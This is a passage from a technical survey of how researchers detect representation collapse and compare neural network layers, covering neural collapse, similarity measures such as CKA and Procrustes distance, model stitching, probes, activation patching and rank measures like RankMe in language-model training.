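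The improvement seems to come mainly from constraining the encoder, and less from matching supply to demand. Sun, Feng and colleagues also tried VCReg on the other control model, INTACT. VCReg is a penalty that applies variance and covariance terms like those of VICReg directly to the encoder. At its best weight it reached 94.75 percent success, compared with 95.42 percent for SADL, and none of its 15 runs collapsed. SADL was less sensitive to the choice of weight. Its worst run reached 91.17 percent, compared with 87.42 percent for VCReg.

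### Neural collapse in good classifiers

Classifiers trained with labels also lose most of the variation in their activations while still performing well. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It appears in the last layer before the output when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The activations of each class gather around their mean, and the class means end up equally far apart.

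Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure the gathering with

NC₁ = (1/*C*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺),

where *C* is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix along its nonzero directions. NC₁ approaches 0 as the classes tighten relative to the distances between them. Like the distance ratio, it doesn't respond to overall scale.

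Ten equally distant class means span only nine directions, so a fully collapsed classifier for ten equally large classes has an effective rank of 9, even if the layer has 512 coordinates. This low rank reflects the task, because the labels determine which distances should disappear. In a self-supervised encoder, it would be a warning. The loss also prevents all the activations from collapsing to a single point, since a classifier with the same activations for every input can do no better than guess.

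Tightening the classes further can help. In *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2025), Sbailò and Ghiringhelli added a strong penalty on the squared length of the last hidden layer's activations. The penalty pulls all activations towards zero while the classification loss keeps the classes apart, so each class ends up at nearly a single point. They report large gains in robustness to altered inputs, and note that generalisation and robustness keep improving while ordinary neural collapse sets in.

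Researchers disagree about how far neural collapse extends beyond the training images. Yang and colleagues describe one study that found it only on the training set and another that also found it on test images and new classes.

### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Neural collapse suggests that a classifier discards everything about a picture except its class. Yang and colleagues tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on only these five labels, which did not require it to distinguish airplanes from dogs.

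By the usual measures, the network collapsed into five classes. NC₁ fell towards 0, and the five class means became equally distant. But the average squared distance between two airplanes was still smaller than between an airplane and a dog. Ten clusters, one for each original class, formed early in training and later drew together into five.

To find out how much of the original structure remained, Yang and colleagues reduced each merged class's activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps nearby points together, and split them into two clusters with *k*-means. This gave ten reconstructed labels without using the original ones. A linear classifier trained on the activations with these labels was right on more than 93 percent of test pictures from the original ten classes, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained normally. The separate clusters were still visible in distances and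 plots after 1,000 passes through the data.

The experiment made recovery fairly easy because the clustering method was set to find two groups in each merged class, and airplanes look very different from dogs. Finer distinctions, such as between two breeds of dog, might not survive as well. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can bring two groups very close together and still leave a difference that a simple classifier can detect.

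Small remaining variation may carry information or may be only noise. In the merged classes, small differences separated airplanes from dogs almost perfectly, while in the collapsed LeWorldModel runs, the remaining differences were rounding noise. Testing a probe on inputs it has not seen can distinguish these cases, because noise won't predict the labels of those inputs.

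## Testing similarity measures against behaviour, 2021 to 2026

A similarity score can drop because a network has lost information it needs, or because of a difference its later layers ignore. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether common measures can distinguish these cases. They call a measure sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it ignores changes that don't. They ran the tests because two measures, CKA and PWCCA, disagreed about which layers of different networks are most alike.

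### Deleting directions from BERT

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT base models that differed only in their random starting weights. BERT base is a language model with 12 layers of 768 coordinates. They expected layer 7 of one model to be close to layer 7 of the other. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own model. By CKA, it was closer to layer 7 of the second model than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell in between and separated layers once they were four or five layers apart.

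To test sensitivity, they deliberately caused a dimensional collapse in the last layer. They deleted its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary, one by one, starting with the smallest variance. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probe was 80 percent accurate before any deletion, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A deletion counted as detectable once a measure gave a larger distance between the damaged layer and the original than between two BERT models with different starting weights.

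| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% |

A layer that has lost about 745 of its 768 directions can still score as high on CKA as a normal model with different starting weights, even though the probe's advantage over guessing has fallen by more than half.

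CKA doesn't detect the damage because directions with little variance barely affect it. Procrustes distance is more sensitive to them. Suppose a layer varies along three directions with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, and someone deletes the two with standard deviation 1. CKA between the layer before and after is 0.9999. If both versions of the layer are first rescaled to norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.02, about 200 times CKA's drop from 1.

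### Correlations with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then turned the two tests into a general procedure. They collected a set of representations and took the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. For every other representation, they computed its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy between them. A good measure should give larger distances when the accuracy gaps are larger, so they reported the rank correlation between the two.

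| What varied | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's starting weights and layer depth | Probe that matches questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT's starting weights and deleted components | Probe for film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT's fine-tuning run | Model on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Model on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
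| BERT's pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Model on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| An image network's starting weights and layer depth | Probe for house-number digits | 0.36 | 0.37 | Not computable |
| An image network's starting weights | Model on corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not computable |

PWCCA has no values for image networks because their layers had more coordinates than there were inputs.

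All the high correlations come from probes trained on BERT's activations. These probes show what a new classifier can read from a layer. Correlations are much lower in the rows about the models' own answers, and all the measures are nearly useless for numerical reasoning and corrupted pictures. A small distance between two models is therefore weak evidence that they will behave alike on unusual inputs.

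The misleading sentence pairs also complicate the idea of specificity, because they show that differences in random starting points, which a specific measure was supposed to ignore, sometimes matter a great deal. The fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to almost 60 percent. All three measures detected part of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences alone.

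Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes distance for its consistency, but this advantage did not hold for other networks. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) repeated both tests on image networks. When components were deleted, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for Procrustes distance and from 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. When depth varied, the correlation for Procrustes distance reached 0.99 on a convolutional network trained on pictures of house numbers, but was not significant on a transformer trained on the same pictures.

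### Changing CKA without changing what a network does

CKA can also fall to almost zero when very little has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer with a copy of itself in which a single input's activation moves away from the rest. As that distance grows without limit, linear CKA approaches

(1/(*n* − 1)) × (‖x‖²/*m*) × √PR,

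where *n* is the number of inputs, x is the activation before the move, *m* is the mean squared length of all the activations, and PR is their participation ratio, all after subtracting the mean. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an activation of typical length, the limit is 7.07/9,999, or about 0.0007. The other 9,999 activations haven't moved relative to one another.

The outlier has to move a long way to lower CKA. Its entry in the table of dot products starts to match all the others combined at a distance of about √(*n*/√PR) typical lengths. In this example that distance is 38 lengths, where CKA is still roughly 0.7. Davari and colleagues also had to shift one picture's activation a long way to lower CKA in an image network.

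Language models can produce outliers of this size without any tampering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's activation had a peak length ratio of about 310. If the reference inputs include such a token, CKA will be close to 0 when only one of the two models gives it a huge activation, and close to 1 when both do, regardless of the other tokens' activations. Davari and colleagues cite an example of the second case in image networks, where a few dominant images had made the late layers of large networks seem so similar.

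Moving a whole class lowers CKA more than moving one picture. Davari and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer of an image network, and it sorted about 91 percent of 10,000 pictures correctly. They then shifted one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted layers quickly fell to 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90 percent accuracy.

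They also trained a network to change its CKA scores. One term in the training loss kept the network's outputs the same, and another pushed the CKA between each pair of layers towards a chosen value. Accuracy was 85.9 percent at the start, 85.5 percent after they maximised the CKA between all layers, and 85.4 percent after they minimised it. They also arranged the scores so that a plot of them showed a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy never below 85.3 percent. In the network with maximised scores, training had moved part of one class far from everything else, which is the kind of shift the theory describes. CKA is therefore a risky training target, since a network can reach a high score by displacing a few activations.

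Davari and colleagues made these changes deliberately and say many applications may never encounter them. But ordinary noise can lower CKA too. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a layer that uses *k* directions and a copy with strong, irrelevant noise spread over many more directions. For *n* inputs, the CKA between them is at most about √(*k*/*n*), which is 0.1 for 10 directions and 1,000 inputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for networks that compute the same function. A low CKA is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not by itself show that a network has lost or gained anything.

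### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison so far, evaluated 24 similarity measures with six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

Two of the tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others check whether models trained the same way look more similar than models trained differently. The training differs in how many labels were random, how reliably a planted clue indicated the answer, or how much the data was altered. The sixth checks whether layers look less similar the further apart they are within a network.

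No measure was consistently best. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The table shows three measures on one language model, BERT trained on film reviews, and one image network, ResNet18 trained on 100 categories. Jaccard similarity compares lists of nearest neighbours, as mKNN does. In the rows on random labels, planted clues and altered data, a score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. The other rows show rank correlations.

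| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | BERT: Jaccard | ResNet18: CKA | ResNet18: Procrustes | ResNet18: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Planted clues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
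| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Although CKA ranked first among the measures for language models, on BERT it tracked differences in predictions only moderately well and did not track differences in accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models and Jaccard similarity for image networks, but advise choosing a measure to suit the task.

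Their results also show how much rescaling matters. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 on BERT's random-label test when they first rescaled each layer to the same overall size, and 0.86 when they didn't. In this case, the size of the activations carried information about how the model had been trained, and the usual rescaling removed it.

None of ReSi's six tests includes a collapsed network, so a high ranking in ReSi doesn't show that a measure can detect collapse. Nearly all of the tests also use only the last hidden layer.

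### Model stitching

Researchers can test directly whether one network can use another's activations, instead of correlating a similarity score with behaviour. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method, called model stitching, in 2015, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) developed it into a general tool for comparing networks.

1. Choose a layer in each network and freeze all the weights.
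2. Keep A's layers up to the chosen layer, and B's layers after its chosen layer.
3. Put a small new layer between the two halves, usually an affine map, which multiplies each activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In a transformer, every token goes through the same map.
4. Train only this new layer, so that the joined network does B's task as well as possible.
5. Divide the joined network's accuracy by B's own accuracy. A result near 1 means that B's later layers can use what A's earlier layers produce.

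The stitching layer has to be simple, because a deep network could solve much of the task by itself, and success would then be weak evidence about A's activations.

Stitching in only one direction can miss complete collapse. Suppose A sorts pictures into ten classes with 90 percent accuracy, while B's chosen layer gives the same activation for every picture, so B's accuracy is 10 percent, the level of chance. Stitching A into B gives a perfect ratio of 1, because the joined network can also reach 10 percent. Stitching B into A gives a ratio of about 0.11, because no map can recover the class from a constant, and accuracy stays at 10 percent compared with A's original 90. If the norm of the activations only shrinks, the ratio stays at 1 in both directions, since the stitching layer can scale them back to their original length.

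Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give the general reason in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Stitching A into B tests whether A's layer provides all the task information that B's layer does, but not whether it provides more. They therefore compute a ratio for each direction and use the lower one as the score. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks, the results often differed widely between the two directions.

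### Similar function, different representation

Almudévar and Ortega use the two directions to separate functional from representational similarity, which similarity scores tend to mix. Two layers are functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about that task. They are representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input as a whole, so that one could reconstruct either layer from the other.

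Representational similarity implies functional similarity on every task that depends only on the input. The reverse is not true, because two layers can encode the same information about the task and differ in everything else. Suppose one layer encodes the animal in a picture and the colour of the background, and another encodes only the animal. Both are equally useful for naming the animal, but only the first can be used to identify the background colour.

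To measure representational similarity, Almudévar and Ortega predict one layer from the other with the best map of a given type and compute

1 − (MSE of the prediction / variance of the predicted layer).

They do this in both directions and keep the lower value. The score depends on which maps they allow. It never fell when the map could stretch directions as well as rotate them, so two layers can look different under a strict comparison and almost the same under a looser one. When they allowed only rotation and overall scaling, variation in their score accounted for 94 percent of the variation in CKA across layer pairs, but only 65 percent of the variation in SVCCA.

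In the networks tested, pairs with a similarity score near 1 almost always kept more than 95 percent of their accuracy after stitching, but so did many pairs with low scores. Two models can therefore be far apart and still behave the same way on the tested task.

The choice of task also affects measured functional similarity. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained on 100 fine categories and tested them again on 20 broad groups of those categories. With rare exceptions, layers were at least as functionally similar on the broad groups as on the fine categories. A network can therefore pass a coarse test after losing fine detail, such as the difference between two kinds of flower. All of this evidence comes from image networks, and Almudévar and Ortega leave open whether the results hold for transformers.

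### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

Stitching can also give good accuracy when the two layers have little in common. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could stitch a late layer of a small image network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer may produce activations that differ from those the receiving layers normally receive but still happen to give the right answers.

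Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took this objection much further in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and types of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. This probably worked because the stitching layer had little to do. If the noise has one cluster for each of ten classes, an affine map only needs to move each cluster centre to a point that the receiving network assigns to the right class. Successful stitching then shows that the classes are separable, which is also true of a classifier that has undergone neural collapse, but does not show what else the layers represent.

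Balogh and Jelasity tested Hernandez and colleagues' suspicion. They trained ten copies each of two image networks, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the small vision transformer ViT-Ti, and repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between copies. They also checked whether each layer is most similar to itself within one network.

| Method | Finds itself, ResNet-18 | Finds itself, ViT-Ti | Finds its counterpart, ResNet-18 | Finds its counterpart, ViT-Ti |
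|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |

When stitching was trained on the task, some other layer of the transformer scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer itself in three out of four cases. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each receiving layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally gets. In most cases, the detector completely separated the stitched activations from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and initialised the stitching layer as the identity map. Training on the task had moved the activations away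 from their normal range, with a small gain in accuracy.

### Direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity's remedy is direct matching, which fits the stitching layer without training on the task. It chooses the affine map that minimises the distance between A's mapped activations and B's own activations for the same inputs. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, and it needs no labels. Researchers run the joined network and measure its accuracy only after fitting the map. With this method, the stitched activations stayed within the normal range whenever accuracy was high.

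In Ding and colleagues' tests, accuracy after direct matching did well on every network. Its rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 in tests that deleted components and from 0.89 to 0.98 in tests that varied depth. The distance remaining after matching was less reliable and had no significant correlation in one depth test. The comparison somewhat favours functional matching, because the tests define a difference by accuracy.

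Direct matching can be too strict. It treats errors in all directions alike, including directions that B's later layers ignore, and it gives most weight to B's largest coordinates. If B's layer had a massive activation, the fit would mostly reproduce that one coordinate. A failure of direct matching is therefore weaker evidence of a functional difference than a failure of stitching trained on the task. Balogh and Jelasity argue that two layers are functionally different if even a stitching layer trained for accuracy can't make the joined network work.

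### Stitching that takes blind spots into account

Direct matching still doesn't show whether two networks use the same features of a picture. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by using network A's invariances, the changes to a picture that it doesn't respond to, to alter the stitching layer's training data.

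1. For each training picture, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's chosen layer gives almost the same activation as for the picture.
2. Show this new image to the complete network B and record B's output.
3. Train the stitching layer so that the joined network gives the same output for the new image.
4. Measure how well the joined network agrees with B on ordinary test pictures.

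A represents the new image and the original picture almost identically. If B does too, the stitching layer learns the right map. If B relies on features that A doesn't use, B's output for the new image will be different, and the stitching layer learns to give wrong answers for ordinary pictures. The method needs B's outputs as targets because the true labels would give the new images the same targets as the originals, however B responded to them.

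Athanasiadis and colleagues trained network A on pictures with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class, and network B on normal pictures. A learned to use the pixel and did little better than guessing without it. Standard stitching and direct matching still reported high similarity in the deep layers, but with the new method, agreement quickly fell to the level of guessing. Standard stitching had also suggested earlier that networks trained to withstand adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes) work much like ordinary ones, but the new method found clear differences.

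Whether networks that use different features should count as dissimilar depends on how similarity is defined. Standard stitching is the right test for engineers who only want to combine parts of two networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for judging which score is correct. They tested only image classifiers, and making noise match an activation would be harder with text, because tokens can't change by small amounts.

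### What probes and patching add

Stitching tests a whole layer, but researchers studying training often want to know about one distinction, such as whether a model still represents the tone of a question. A linear probe can test whether that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. If a layer has one coordinate for a question's topic and one for its tone, and every later weight on the tone coordinate is zero, a probe for tone will be right every time even though tone never affects the answer.

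A linear probe can also fail when the information is still present. Suppose polite questions give the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and rude ones give (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. Multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for polite and −1 for rude, and later layers could learn an equivalent operation. If a probe gets worse after training, the network may have lost the information or may have encoded it in another way. A nonlinear probe can help distinguish these cases. A few probes also test only the distinctions that someone thought to check. Ding and colleagues found that models with similar probe accuracy often performed very differently on unusual inputs.

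Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Researchers run the model on the polite question and save an activation from one layer. They then run it on the rude question, replace the activation at the same place with the saved one, and run the later layers. If the answer changes to the one for the polite question, the activation at that place influences the answer. In the example with separate coordinates, patching the tone coordinate would not change the answer, but patching the topic coordinate from a question on another topic would.

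A patch without effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because the network may hold a second copy. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 for rude and 0 for polite, and later layers use the larger of them. Replacing the first coordinate in the rude run with its polite value gives (0, 1), whose maximum is still 1, so the answer stays the same. Replacing it in the polite run with its rude value gives (1, 0), which raises the maximum from 0 to 1 and changes the answer. Patching in both directions and patching several places together therefore help.

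A patch that has an effect also needs careful interpretation. A mixture such as (0, 1) never occurs in a normal run, so the later layers may be reacting to an unusual activation, as can happen in stitching. Patching a complete activation also carries over everything in it, including the topic and length of the question. The result shows that something at that location matters for those prompts, but does not identify it.

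Patching can also fail to distinguish successful training from collapse. Swapping the activations for a polite and a rude version of the same question leaves the answer unchanged if training has removed the effect of tone. It also does so if the layer has become constant, because the swap then replaces a vector with itself. A patch from a question about a different topic can separate the two cases. If it covers all token positions of the layer, it should make the successfully trained model answer the other question, but it will change nothing in the collapsed model.

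## Rank as a warning of collapse in language models, 2022 to 2026

Falling rank has been an unreliable warning of collapse in language models. The idea comes from work on image encoders: if a network loses directions when it collapses, a drop in rank should reveal the damage early. Researchers can compute rank from activations at every checkpoint, without labels and without the task or chosen distinction that probes, stitching and patching require.

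### How RankMe works

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed a rank score for choosing between self-supervised image encoders. The training loss is a poor guide there, since a collapsed encoder can have a perfect one. The score is

RankMe(Z) = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ + ε.

Z holds the encoder's outputs for *n* pictures, one per row. Each singular value σₖ of Z corresponds to one of a set of perpendicular directions. It is the square root of the sum of all the outputs' squared components along that direction. The constant ε, about 10⁻⁷, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. RankMe is about 1 when all outputs lie on one line through the origin, and it equals the number of coordinates in each output when all singular values are the same.

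RankMe's formula doesn't subtract the mean, which helps reveal complete collapse. Suppose an encoder with 128 output coordinates gives the same vector of length 1 for every picture, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each coordinate. The shared vector dominates the singular values, and RankMe is about 2.5. Subtracting the mean would leave only the noise and raise the score to nearly 128.

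Rank limits a linear classifier because multiplying a network's outputs by a weight matrix cannot add directions. If the outputs span five directions, the classifier's scores span at most six, including one from its constant offset. Garrido and colleagues show that the best possible accuracy on the training pictures therefore rises with rank until the rank exceeds the number of classes.

### Evidence from image encoders

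To test RankMe, Garrido and colleagues trained 110 encoders with five methods, including SimCLR and VICReg, and varied settings such as the loss weights and the learning rate. They computed RankMe from the projector's outputs on 25,600 training images. Then they trained linear classifiers on the encoders' activations before the projector, using 11 datasets. Within each method, a higher RankMe generally went with higher accuracy, even on datasets the encoders had not trained on.

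They also used RankMe to choose training settings, always taking the value that gave the highest rank. Across nine choices, accuracy measured after the projector was on average 0.3 points lower than when they chose by labelled ImageNet accuracy, and at most 1.3 points lower. RankMe works well for this purpose and needs no labels.

Garrido and colleagues call high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Among the VICReg encoders, the one with the highest rank was not the best at recognising car models, and some full-rank encoders performed badly. They therefore advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method.

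### Different measures under the same names

RankMe uses singular values where the effective rank uses eigenvalues, and it doesn't subtract the mean. Once the mean is subtracted, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values. Squaring increases the largest direction's share of the total, so the effective rank is lower than centred RankMe. The table adds centred RankMe and the stable rank to the earlier example of a layer with the eigenvalues (3, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

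| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe, centred | Entropy of the singular values' shares | 3.5 |
| Effective rank | Entropy of the eigenvalues' shares | 2.3 |
| Participation ratio | Squared sum of the eigenvalues / sum of their squares | 1.7 |
| Stable rank | Sum of the eigenvalues / largest eigenvalue | 1.3 |

Papers on language models often mix up these names. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) and *Logic Before Language* (2026) both use "RankMe" for the effective rank. A published value is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

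### Falling rank during sequential post-training

Developers usually train a finished language model further in several stages, for example on instructions, mathematics, code and refusals of unsafe requests. Liu and colleagues measured whether these stages reduce the rank and make later learning harder. After each stage, they ran the model on the same 12,000 texts and computed the effective rank divided by the layer's width. They also gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and recorded its score. The table shows the results for one sequence of stages with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

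| Checkpoint | Effective rank / width | Average cosine similarity | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| After safety training | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |
| After a short return to general instructions | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65.2 |

Meanwhile, the score on each stage's own training task rose from 54.2 to 70.1, with a small dip after the code stage, so ordinary evaluation would not have shown the loss of learning ability.

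Liu and colleagues explain the link with a simplified linear model. If a new task depends on a direction in which the activations hardly vary, the number of examples needed to learn it is inversely proportional to the variance in that direction, so halving the variance doubles the number of examples. But the effective rank can't show whether the variance shrank in the direction a particular task depends on.

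A single sequence is weak evidence that falling rank causes the difficulty. Over the first five checkpoints, the correlation between rank and the new-task score is 0.99. But the stage number also correlates with the score, at −0.985, so anything that changed steadily would have predicted it almost as well. The last row is more informative because another stage of training raised both the rank and the score, but general instructions may have helped with the new task directly.

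Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four models. In each model, safety training produced the highest collapse index and the lowest new-task score. However, the index averages rank with several other measures, and the comparison covers only four kinds of training data. Scores may have been lowest after safety training because it resembles the new tasks least.

The rank values are also surprisingly high. The effective rank here is 74 percent of the width, whereas Wang measured 0.1 to 30 percent on Qwen3-0.6B, a newer model from the same family, depending on the layer and normalisation. The models and texts differ, but such a large gap suggests that the two papers also process activations differently.

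Li and colleagues found that the rank moved in the opposite direction under similar training. In models based on Llama 8B, both fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferred answers raised the effective rank, while performance on data unlike the training data got worse. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered the rank and improved the trained behaviour, but made the answers less varied. They measured only the last token of each text, in the last layer, so their result doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues', but it does show that a falling rank is not a general sign of harmful post-training.

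Rank can fall even as a model improves. Li and colleagues tracked OLMo-2 and Pythia models through their initial training and found that the effective rank fell, rose two- to threefold, and fell again. The models produced repetitive text during the first fall, but during the second they got better at answering questions that require longer context.

### A healthy layer with an effective rank of 1.06

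Wang's workshop paper tests rank measures on Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 coordinates. Before any further training, a layer halfway through the model had an effective rank of 1.06 and a RankMe of 120.13.

The low value comes from the massive activations described earlier, which put 99.5 percent of the variance into a single direction. If the remaining 0.5 percent is spread evenly over the other 1,023 directions, the effective rank is 1.07, the highest value possible. If it all lies in just one of them, the effective rank is 1.03. The layer could therefore lose 1,022 of its 1,024 directions while its effective rank fell by only 0.04.

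RankMe can fall further because it uses singular values. The dominant direction holds 99.5 percent of the variance, but if the rest is spread evenly, that direction makes up only 31 percent of the sum of the singular values. Centred RankMe would then be about 227, and it would fall below 2 if only two directions remained.

The directions that the effective rank leaves out can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from OLMo-2-7B's activations, and its accuracy on science questions fell only from 97.0 to 96.6 percent. Accuracy dropped to 15.5 percent when they kept only those ten directions.

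Wang restored the effective rank by rescaling every token's activation to the same length. This raised the effective rank from 1.06 to 308.96 and reduced the largest direction's share of the variance from 99.5 to 5.8 percent. The measurement used about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts. If only the first token of each text has a massive activation, these tokens make up 0.8 percent of the total. Before rescaling, their activations would need to be about 155 times as long as those of the other tokens to account for 99.5 percent of the summed squared lengths. After rescaling, they account for 0.8 percent.

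Rescaling barely changed the effective rank of the last layer, from 192.90 to 192.19, because the model already normalises its activations just before that point. Even without massive activations, readings from different layers aren't interchangeable. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in eight models, effective rank rises through the early layers, peaks and then levels off.

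### Rising rank in a damaged model

Wang then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B in four ways, each with three random seeds, and measured the last layer after 1,000 updates. The healthy runs used a varied set of instructions and answers. The other runs used a learning rate 15 times as high, repeated the same eight examples, or trained on one category of questions. The loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct next token in held-out text.

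| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.530 | 174.8 |
| One category of questions | 2.586 | 179.4 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.153 | 183.2 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.429 | 329.2 |

Repeating eight examples did the most damage. The loss was 75 percent higher than in the healthy runs, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about one-seventh of the probability. But the effective rank almost doubled and centred RankMe rose from 812.6 to 877.9, so choosing the model with the highest rank would have selected the worst one.

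The activations had spread out. During one of these runs, their total variance rose from 649.6 to 820.3. Every token was rescaled to a squared length of 1,024, which equals the total variance plus the squared length of the mean activation, so the squared length of the mean fell from about 374 to 204. The share of the variance along the direction with the most variance also fell, from 13 to 9 percent. Wang calls this dispersion and doesn't claim to know why overfitting produces it.

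A high learning rate instead lowered centred RankMe by 3.6 standard deviations, as the usual interpretation predicts. But the effective rank was slightly higher than in the healthy runs, though the difference was within the variation between seeds. The evidence that a rising rank is a sign of damage also comes mainly from training on repeated examples, since training on one category hardly raised the loss.

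### Why centring can reverse the direction

In a second experiment, Wang trained the model normally for 300 updates with each of three seeds. Wang then trained copies of each checkpoint for 600 more updates, either normally or with a harmful change. One of the harmful changes, training on mathematics problems at eight times the usual learning rate, was new. The table gives the change in RankMe for each seed, except in the healthy row, which covers only the first.

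| Continued training | Final held-out loss | Change in uncentred RankMe | Change in centred RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.55 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Learning rate too high | 3.14 to 3.33 | +14.4, +10.5, −1.5 | −4.7, −6.7, −16.4 |
| Eight repeated examples | 3.95 to 4.60 | +99.6, +109.4, +95.8 | +66.0, +74.0, +64.6 |
| Mathematics | 2.97 to 2.99 | +13.7, +18.0, +15.9 | +3.3, +3.8, +3.7 |

With the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell for every seed, while uncentred RankMe rose for two of the three. Without centring, the mean activation adds a direction with a very large singular value. If training shrinks the mean, the singular values become more even, and uncentred RankMe can rise even as the variation around the mean becomes concentrated in fewer directions.

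Suppose the mean contributes a singular value of 3, and three directions perpendicular to it have singular values of 1 each. Uncentred RankMe is 3.46 and centred RankMe is 3. Training then reduces the mean's singular value to 1 and raises one of the others to 2. Uncentred RankMe rises to 3.79, but centred RankMe falls to 2.83.

This probably explains Wang's result. The average cosine similarity between tokens fell when the learning rate was too high, and for token vectors of equal length, that similarity falls exactly when their mean shrinks. The similarity fell in every kind of training that Wang compared with the healthy runs, including the nearly harmless one. In image encoders, by contrast, collapse makes outputs more similar.

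Uncentred RankMe detects a nearly constant layer, which centring can make look varied. Centred RankMe is better at detecting a narrowing of the variation around the mean. Reporting the length of the mean alongside centred RankMe distinguishes the two effects.

### Rank alarms and false alarms

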